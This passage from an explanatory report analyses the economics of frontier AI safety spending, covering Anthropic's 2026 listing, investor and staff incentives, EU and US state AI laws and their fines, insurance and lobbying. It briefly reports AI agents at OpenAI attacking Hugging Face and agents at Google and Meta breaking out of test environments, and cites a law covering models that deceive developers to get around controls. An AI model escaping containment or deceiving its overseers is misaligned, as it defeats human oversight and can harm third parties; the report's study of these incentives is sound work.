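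When chips are scarce, a safety experiment uses computing power that the company could have used to earn revenue. In the third quarter Anthropic earned about $1.71 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. The company owes its suppliers the dollar either way, so giving a dollar's worth of computing to safety researchers costs it $1.71 in lost revenue. In the worked example this changes the left side of the first-order condition from 1 to 1.71. If all the safety work consisted of computing, spending would fall from $179 million to $102 million, and the remaining risk would rise from 2.9% to 4.9%. The $1.71 is an average over all of Anthropic's computing, so the loss from any particular experiment could be larger or smaller.

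The same contracts would have the opposite effect if Anthropic reserved more capacity than its customers used. It could then lend the spare chips to a safety team at almost no extra cost. Fixed commitments therefore restrict safety work most when business is going well. A slump would free chips, but it would also put pressure on salaries and release dates.

Engineers are scarce too. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. That average shows why a product manager can make a strong case against moving an engineer to a safety team, although it doesn't measure how much revenue the company would lose by moving one person.

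Wang and Soni report that Anthropic, in its draft, described safety work as resource-intensive with unclear returns, and did not tell investors how much it spends on that work. This is the measurement problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, at the level of a whole company. Investors can see computing costs to the nearest hundred million dollars, but they have no comparable figure for safety that would let them reward a company that spends more on it or question one that spends less.

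Anthropic's public filing plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, according to thezvi, because the company wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can. Amodei was much firmer on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times reported him saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that more of its talent would have to go into checking them. If he keeps that promise, safety teams should hold on to their chips and staff even in quarters when the company can't meet customer demand.

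### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced eight days earlier. The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders and costs. Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, on a day when the main American indices fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*.

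Anthropic received no money from the first-day gain because it had already sold its shares at $83. The share price still matters to managers because it determines the cost of raising more money.

At $83 a share, Anthropic could raise another $50 billion by issuing new shares equal to about 3.3% of the company. At half that price it would have to issue 6.7%, leaving existing shareholders, including the founders and staff, with a smaller part of the business. The company could borrow instead. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes for an investment-grade credit rating, which would depend on lenders' confidence in future revenue.

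Anthropic's shareholders want different things from the company. "They've got to get to profitability soon," the investment manager Bill Gunderson said in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Analysts' early valuations ranged from $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research, according to The Tech Portal. Index funds might buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to one estimate in Khaleej Times. These funds hold whatever is in the index, so a single late model release is unlikely to make them sell.

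A company can avoid quarterly scrutiny by staying private. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. But private investors can write their own demands into the deal.

### Conditions attached to private money

In spring 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI. Under the terms it announced that April, SoftBank could cut the amount to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by the end of the year. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors could earn only limited returns. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and the nonprofit kept formal control.

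SoftBank's condition concerned OpenAI's legal form and set no budgets. It mattered for safety because the restructuring settled how much power a charity with a safety mission would have over the business, and OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars if it took too long to restructure. The deadline also gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware leverage, because OpenAI needed them not to object and had more reason to make concessions with every month they waited. SoftBank's terms are a clear case of investors shaping a company's governance, but they are not evidence that OpenAI cut any safety work to meet them.

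Investors can also pay in stages, which can give them influence without a vote while they still have money to hand over. Amazon had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google committed up to $40 billion and paid $10 billion at the start, according to KSL. Anthropic, however, will pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, over three times the most that Amazon has said it will invest.

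### Staff shares and lock-up periods

AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which makes employees investors too. Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding before the listing. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price set in advance. Once the share trades above that price, the option's value rises and falls dollar for dollar with it, so a one-dollar move in the share price changes the total value of Anthropic's options by up to $1.77 billion. If the 5,300 employees held all the options in equal amounts, which they surely don't, each employee's holding would gain or lose up to about $330,000.

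A safety researcher who argues for delaying a release may therefore be putting their own savings at risk, along with those of everyone else in the room. Even if nobody applies pressure, this can make the case for releasing on time seem a little more reasonable.

Under a lock-up, existing shareholders agree not to sell for a fixed period after a listing, so that a rush of sales doesn't push down the price. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027, and the co-founders and other large holders up to 365 days. However, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, The Tech Portal reports.

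The lock-up gives staff a strong interest in the share price in spring 2027. A successful new model before then would raise the value of their shares, while a serious accident would lower it before they could sell. The lock-up therefore encourages caution about harms that would appear within months, but not about harms that take years to appear, because staff can sell before then. The founders have the longest wait and the largest stakes, worth nearly $150 billion together at the listing price. They have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens the personal motive, although a founder who wants to give away more money also benefits from a higher price.

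Employees can also push back against financial pressure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that competitive pressure could pull it away from its mission and damage the culture it relies on to attract talented people, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Someone who joined because of the mission may leave if the company abandons it, and replacing experienced researchers is slow. The threat of resignations is weakest just before a lock-up ends, when leaving on principle may cost employees the most money.

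### What customers pay for

Anthropic's accounts give some support to Amodei's claim that businesses want models they can control. The company depends on large customers, who can complain effectively. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Five customers provided a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney. If one of them stopped trusting Claude with its work, the loss would be obvious in the next quarterly results.

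Faults that appear after release are also expensive to fix. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model already in use "at significant expense". This gives managers a commercial reason to test before release, which weighs against the cost of delay and grows stronger as customers give models more important work.

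The counterweight is weaker for individual users, whom Anthropic values partly because they recommend Claude to their employers. According to The New Republic, Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody yet fully understands how regular use affects mental health and cognitive development. An employer buying a coding tool has little reason to pay for research into those effects.

Customers also push for looser safeguards, because refusals annoy them immediately and the harm refusals prevent usually falls on someone else. When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it conceded that earlier versions had often refused requests unnecessarily and advertised fewer refusals as an improvement.

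Even an accurate filter can produce many complaints. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. For each dangerous request it stops, it will block about 100 harmless ones. The customers who sent those harmless requests can complain to the company or try a rival, but nobody will tell the company about the attack it prevented.

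A company can answer these complaints by building a better filter or relaxing the existing one. Building a better filter takes researchers and computing power, so a company that wants quick results may prefer to relax the one it has. In the example, relaxing the filter enough to halve the wrong refusals would please 50 customers for every dangerous request it now stops, but would also let more dangerous requests through. This counts as an override if the company's own safety rules called for the stricter setting. A fall in refusals doesn't prove that an override happened, since a better filter would produce the same fall.

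### How investors price an accident

Some investors treat AI accidents as a financial risk. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that the danger grows as models gain access to real systems. He expects it to affect shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs, slower adoption and a loss of customers' trust. An investor who agrees with him has a financial reason to want the company to spend money on preventing accidents.

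This concern is harder to find in share prices. On 14 and 15 September 2026, after Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development, the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies lost more than $600 billion in value. Traders feared that a slowdown would reduce spending on chips, according to Hindustan Times. The market recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less, and enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped. A single two-day movement with other news around it is limited evidence, but the fall counts against the hope that markets reward caution.

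Reuters reported at the end of September that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of existential risks to humanity. In early October, investors were still discussing a valuation of about $2 trillion. Some lowered their estimates to about $1.5 trillion after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event, The Standard reports. Investors may have already known about the safety risks and allowed for them, but the visible change came after the financial disclosure.

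The year's accidents do not provide a clean measure of how a safety failure affects an AI company's share price. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly listed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Google and Meta also found that their agents had broken out of test environments, but their huge advertising businesses would hide any effect of an AI incident on their share prices. Anthropic's listing makes it possible to measure this effect for the first time at a company that sells little besides AI.

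Insurers are better placed than shareholders to charge for risk, but Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. If so, compulsory insurance of the kind Shavell considered would give AI companies little incentive to prevent such an incident.

Companies can attract money by talking about safety without making anything safer. Rolfes has also said that the largest companies' calls for caution seem intended to win over investors before their stock market listings, and that these companies could shut out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest bet. If he is right, investors are paying partly for safety and partly for a reputation for it. Investors who can't see a company's safety budget have trouble telling whether the reputation is deserved.

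### Investors who own both rivals

At least 95 investors have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PitchBook data cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. An earlier Wired analysis found about 90, which was almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's, according to NDTV's *OpenAI And Anthropic Vying For Funding, But Whose Side Are Investors On?*. Venture capital firms used to avoid investing in two direct competitors because they considered it a conflict of interest. They dropped that rule because they didn't want to miss out on either company.

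Someone who owns equal stakes in both companies gains little when one takes customers from the other. Such an investor should want a calmer race, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much difference this could make. Suppose managers valued each dollar of a rival's profit at w dollars of their own, on behalf of shareholders who own both. The enmity e in the model would then fall from 1 to 1 − w. With two teams, µ equal to 1 and no team aware of anyone's capability, the probability of disaster becomes

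1 − 1/(2(1 − w))

This is 50% when w is zero and 33% when w is a quarter. When w reaches a half, the risk disappears.

w is probably close to zero, because these investors have little power over managers. When Facebook went public, the venture firm Accel Partners owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on the board. Anthropic, by contrast, has raised money from about 300 investors, and its founders hold most of the votes. When the venture firm Sound Ventures, which had already backed OpenAI, wanted to invest in Anthropic, it asked both chief executives for permission, and an investor that needs permission to invest can't insist on a slower release schedule.

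Shared investors could also make the race more dangerous. Michael Torosian, a lawyer at Baker Botts, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026) that "the real risk is information leakage" from one company to the other. In the race model, disaster becomes more likely when two teams know each other's capabilities. Abandoning the old rule against backing competitors has also let both companies draw on the same large pool of money, so neither has had to slow down because the other reached those investors first. An investor who owns shares in both can tolerate either one taking big risks, as long as the damage from a failure stays within that company.

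Anthropic has warned that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Investors who own shares in both Anthropic and a rival that caused such an accident would lose money on both. They therefore have more reason than most to pay for measures that protect the whole industry, such as shared incident reports or companies testing each other's models.

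## What regulators require and what non-compliance costs

Four laws require frontier AI companies to pay for certain safety work whether or not their investors value it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's main duties begin a year later.

| Law | Companies covered | Main work required | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
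|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Documentation and a summary of training content; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
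| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

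The EU AI Act's basic duties are mostly clerical. A company must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The expensive duties apply to makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These companies must test their models, including by deliberately attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

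Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be prepared.

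In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

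A general-purpose image model can fall under the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it and its maker has not built adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse as examples of safeguards. The law firm doubts that terms of use alone would satisfy the test. The rule therefore comes close to specifying the engineering work a company has to pay for, and it covers the same harm that Bengio and colleagues used to illustrate an externality.

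### Three state laws from one template

California, New York and Illinois wrote very similar laws. Each applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and addresses catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws in detail.

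Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. In California, a company that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million, according to the penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). Some overrides are therefore now illegal. But each company writes the rules it can be fined for breaking. A company that allows one week of testing breaks the law if it promised three weeks, but complies if it promised one. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Commercial pressure could thus lead to weaker frameworks rather than violations.

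Incident reporting rules have a similar gap. In Illinois, a company that loses control of a model must report a critical safety incident if someone dies or is injured, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Otherwise it must report only if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape like the July attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only under the deception provision, if at all. California's legislators similarly narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

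California and New York also cut their penalties by 90%. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California also considered requiring audits from 2030, according to another analysis by the same Assembly committee, but the final law does not require them.

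Illinois brought back the audit requirement. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have experience with frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may forbid copying or note-taking. The public gets a summary and a redacted report, and readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic faced a similar limit. The audit covers compliance with the law and with the company's own framework, so an auditor could approve a company with a weak framework.

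New York has put more effort into supervision. Large developers must register with the state and send it quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in models they use internally. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also opened a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review companies' frameworks.

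### Voluntary promises in Washington

The federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it carries no penalty, so it isn't a regulatory demand.

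The Federal Trade Commission could still treat a broken promise under the accord as deception. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Even without a penalty, a company under investigation has to pay legal fees, and its managers have to spend time on the inquiry.

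### A fine compared with a delay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. The table shows how long the company would take to bring in enough revenue to pay each maximum fine at that rate.

| Penalty | Maximum for Anthropic | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 8 minutes |
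| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU fine in 2026, based on 2025 turnover | about $135 million | 17 hours |
| EU fine in 2027, based on 2026 turnover | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |

For a company with steady revenue, a fine of 3% of annual turnover equals 11 days of sales. For Anthropic, it equals fewer days because the EU calculates the fine from the previous financial year's turnover and the company has grown so fast. Its published growth rates imply revenue of roughly $4.5 billion in 2025, and revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion even if the fourth quarter only matched the third.

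A week's delay to a new model costs much less than a week's revenue, because customers keep paying for the existing models. The company loses only a week of the growth that the new model would have brought. The calculation that put a month's delay at $3 billion gives about $700 million for a week. That is too high for the same reason as before. A more cautious figure is a tenth of that, $70 million, which is still 70 times the maximum fine in California.

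Suppose a company could save $70 million by skipping a week of testing that it promised in its framework. If fines were the only consequence, it would compare that saving with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $3 million fine would not deter it even if the authorities were certain to find out. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of paying were 5%, but a $135 million fine would do so only if the chance exceeded 52%. Regulators are seldom required to impose the maximum. If the company expected to pay a tenth of it, the $1.5 billion fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were at least 47%, and the smaller European fine of $135 million would never deter it.

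Detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. The Commission's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit that small depends on companies' employees or customers to report possible violations, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Illinois forbids retaliation against employees who report dangers, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A product engineer who reported a skipped test might not be protected.

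The Commission's power to restrict sales could cost a company far more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, a three-month restriction would cost it about $3.4 billion, over twice the maximum fine for 2027, and the loss would keep growing until the company fixed the problem. Some customers might also switch to a rival permanently. The Commission may hesitate to use this power because European businesses would also lose access to the model. Illinois, by contrast, forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a full year of violations would cost less than three minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

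Other laws can carry larger penalties. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The imaginary company in the worked example expected to pay $5 billion after an accident and spent $179 million on prevention. If it also expected a $1.5 billion fine after any accident, it would spend $217 million and reduce the remaining risk from 2.9% to 2.2%. A $3 million fine would raise its spending by less than $100,000.

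### Compliance work and safety research

There seems to be no official estimate of what these duties cost a frontier company. Latham & Watkins expects that a developer already complying with the California and New York laws won't need to spend significantly more to comply with Illinois's for more than a year. Companies already produce some of the paperwork, since a published system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model, can serve as the transparency report. Even 100 compliance specialists at $1 million a year each would cost a company $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

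A much larger estimate, from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, is of how much the federal government would save if state AI laws were overridden, about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That is a fair concern about AI laws in general, but the heavier duties in these three laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

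Frameworks, registration forms and quarterly summaries can make a model safer only indirectly. A company that must describe its tests has more reason to run them, and outsiders can notice if it stops. Research that lowers risk does so by changing the model or the safeguards around it. The same employee may do both compliance work and research, so a company's compliance budget is a poor measure of how much research it pays for.

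Compliance displaces research when both need the same people or chips and the company doesn't add more. If 100 safety researchers each spend a tenth of their time on documents, the company loses the equivalent of ten researchers. Lawyers and technical writers could take over much of that work, but they can't judge whether a dangerous-capability test was sound. A 72-hour reporting deadline also falls when the staff who understand an incident are busiest investigating it. Managers may then favour the report, because an authority will notice if it is late, while a postponed experiment has no deadline. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, with filing on time as the measurable task.

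Audits could add to the shortage of specialists at first. Latham & Watkins expects few people to qualify as auditors, because traditional auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience. Audit firms may therefore try to hire from the same small group as the companies they inspect.

Regulation can also give safety teams a stronger claim on resources. The Illinois auditor must assess how the company empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance, which Latham & Watkins reads as including whether they have enough authority and resources. A safety manager who can't get computing time for a promised test could then warn that the next audit would probably report the problem. This would help most with work the company has already committed to in its framework, while long-term research not covered by any framework would still have to compete with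 product teams.

### Insurance as a private regulator

An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has its own reasons to inspect a company, charge it more for bad practices and refuse to cover the worst risks. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the drop in care that Shavell expected when insurers cannot observe what a company does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the benefits of insurers' oversight outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which he says did not fund the research.

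If the imaginary company in the worked example is liable for $5 billion, an insurer that charges exactly the expected loss leaves its incentives unchanged, and it still spends $179 million on safety. If it is liable for the full $50 billion, raising its safety spending from $179 million to $512 million cuts its premium from about $1.44 billion to $144 million, so the extra spending is well worth it. Insurance can't replace missing liability, but it can help when a company owns too little to pay for the harm or underestimates the risk. A company that believed the initial risk was 1% would spend nothing on safety without insurance, but an insurer that put the risk at 10% would base the premium on that higher estimate.

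Trout's first condition is a market failure that insurers can correct. He finds several in frontier AI, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that also benefits competitors. Insurance is most useful for catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers already punish companies for faulty products.

The second condition is that insurers are able and willing to make their customers more careful. Some have enforced private safety codes, audited risk management and paid for safety research, but others have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged companies to follow procedures for show and hide information. The outcome depends on the kind of risk, the companies buying the insurance, the insurer and the competition between insurers.

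For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer that covers a few large developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. With no competitors, it would not need to undercharge. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, so that each member would have money at stake in the others' conduct. He would not let a company meet the insurance requirement with a pure captive, an insurer it owns to cover its own risks, because the company would then be judging itself.

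He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires companies to buy this insurance, so the private substitute would still depend on government. A mutual with only a few members would also struggle to cover a very large catastrophe or to price one that has never happened. The state laws do little to increase the liability it would insure, since the New York and Illinois laws give injured people no new right to sue. Insurance looks more promising as an addition to regulation than as a replacement for it.

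### Attempts to change the demands

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence future AI laws. In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes a patchwork of state AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Fines of $1 million are too small to explain this much spending, so the donors probably care more about how strict future laws will be.

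The Trump administration has taken several steps, none of them statutes, to try to stop states from regulating AI developers. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

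Pressure can weaken or block state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In EPIC's view, the change removed important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the administration, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

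Congress could override state laws more securely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which the same two House members introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, the core subjects of the three state laws.

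In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, proposed making it a minimum standard so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the prospects of her version, but their majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

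Industry mainly argues that companies need one set of rules. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict collection of the data they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is weaker for the three frontier laws because they are so similar. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Fiefia, who opposes a freeze, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepted the value of a common standard but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

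Some AI companies have asked for regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that without it, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also warns investors in its prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, NDTV Profit reports. These concerns fit the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which every team would gain if all were safer but no team wants to be safe alone. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters.

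Critics suspect a commercial motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would favour it over start-ups. For the three state laws, the $500 million revenue threshold is a good defence against this charge, because it exempts small start-ups from most of the duties. That defence wouldn't hold for later laws with a lower threshold. Calling for national rules can also be a way to seek lighter ones, if the national law would replace stricter state laws.

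Companies that support a law may also work to limit it. Anthropic helped negotiate amendments to the Illinois bill that moved its effective date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that it created no civil liability, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor's blog. Safety groups and Republican senators also took part, and the blog does not record who wanted which change. A later start gives auditors time to prepare, but the limit on liability is harder to reconcile with the argument that companies should pay for the harm they cause.

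## How much AI companies spend on safety

No frontier AI company appears to have published its safety spending in dollars. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic's draft prospectus contained no such figure. A few partial figures exist. Anthropic released two percentages in September 2026. In August, OpenAI estimated how much computing power it needs to monitor its models, according to Outlook Business. In March, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gave a rough estimate of how many people work on safety.

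| Figure | What it covers | Total | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Computing power for safety work | Computing power for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 12% | Computing power for safety work | Computing power for AI-driven research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 20% | Extra computing power for monitoring | Computing power for the inference that OpenAI monitors | August 2026 | OpenAI, in Outlook Business |
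| Perhaps one planeload | People in safety roles | Staff of generative AI companies | March 2026 | Olson |

No one seems to have published the share of compute that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI uses for safety. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI teams are each part of a larger company, so a company-wide research budget is a poor substitute for an AI total. The lack of a figure isn't evidence of low spending, since Anthropic was presumably doing much the same safety work in the months before it published one.

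### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic chose computing power as a measure partly because outsiders can check it. The use of chips and electricity leaves records, unlike a researcher's attention. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

The 6% is a share of the computing power that Anthropic uses for research and development. It covers work such as alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The calculation excludes the chips that answer customers' requests, so it probably also excludes the filters that screen those requests.

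News reports disagree about what the 12% figure measures. Soni, Mint and Infobae describe it as the share of AI-driven research devoted to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work made up 12% of research computing, which would mean the figure doesn't measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is much narrower than the work Infobae lists. The first reading is the most likely, because three reports support it and they appeared soon after Anthropic's post, while the EconoTimes article came out more than five weeks later.

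If that reading is right, the research that people direct has a lower safety share than the research that AI directs. Suppose AI-driven work uses a fraction a of all research computing. The safety share of the rest is then

(6% − 12% × a)/(1 − a)

If agents use 20% of research computing, and safety work makes up 12% of their computing and 6% of the total, then it makes up 4.5% of the computing that people direct. People's share may be lower because they still direct the largest training runs, which are almost entirely capability work, while agents run many smaller experiments. If agents later used 40% of research computing and neither safety share changed, the overall figure would rise from 6% to 7.5%, even though no manager had decided to give safety more.

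Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counts work as capability work when it advances safety and capability equally. If 5% of the computing that Anthropic classed as capability work served both purposes equally, counting it as safety work would raise the safety share from 6% to 10.7%. A company that wanted to look careful could therefore nearly double its reported share by reclassifying such work.

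A single week is also a small sample. If a large training run had doubled Anthropic's research computing that week, the same safety experiments would have made up 3% of the total. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to have independent evaluators monitor them from inside the company. It expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research may need less computing power than training a frontier model, Infobae reports. The claim serves Anthropic's interests, but it is fair, because many safety experiments study existing models, which takes far less computing power than training new ones. A 6% share is therefore not proof of neglect, and nobody has established what the right share would be.

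### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

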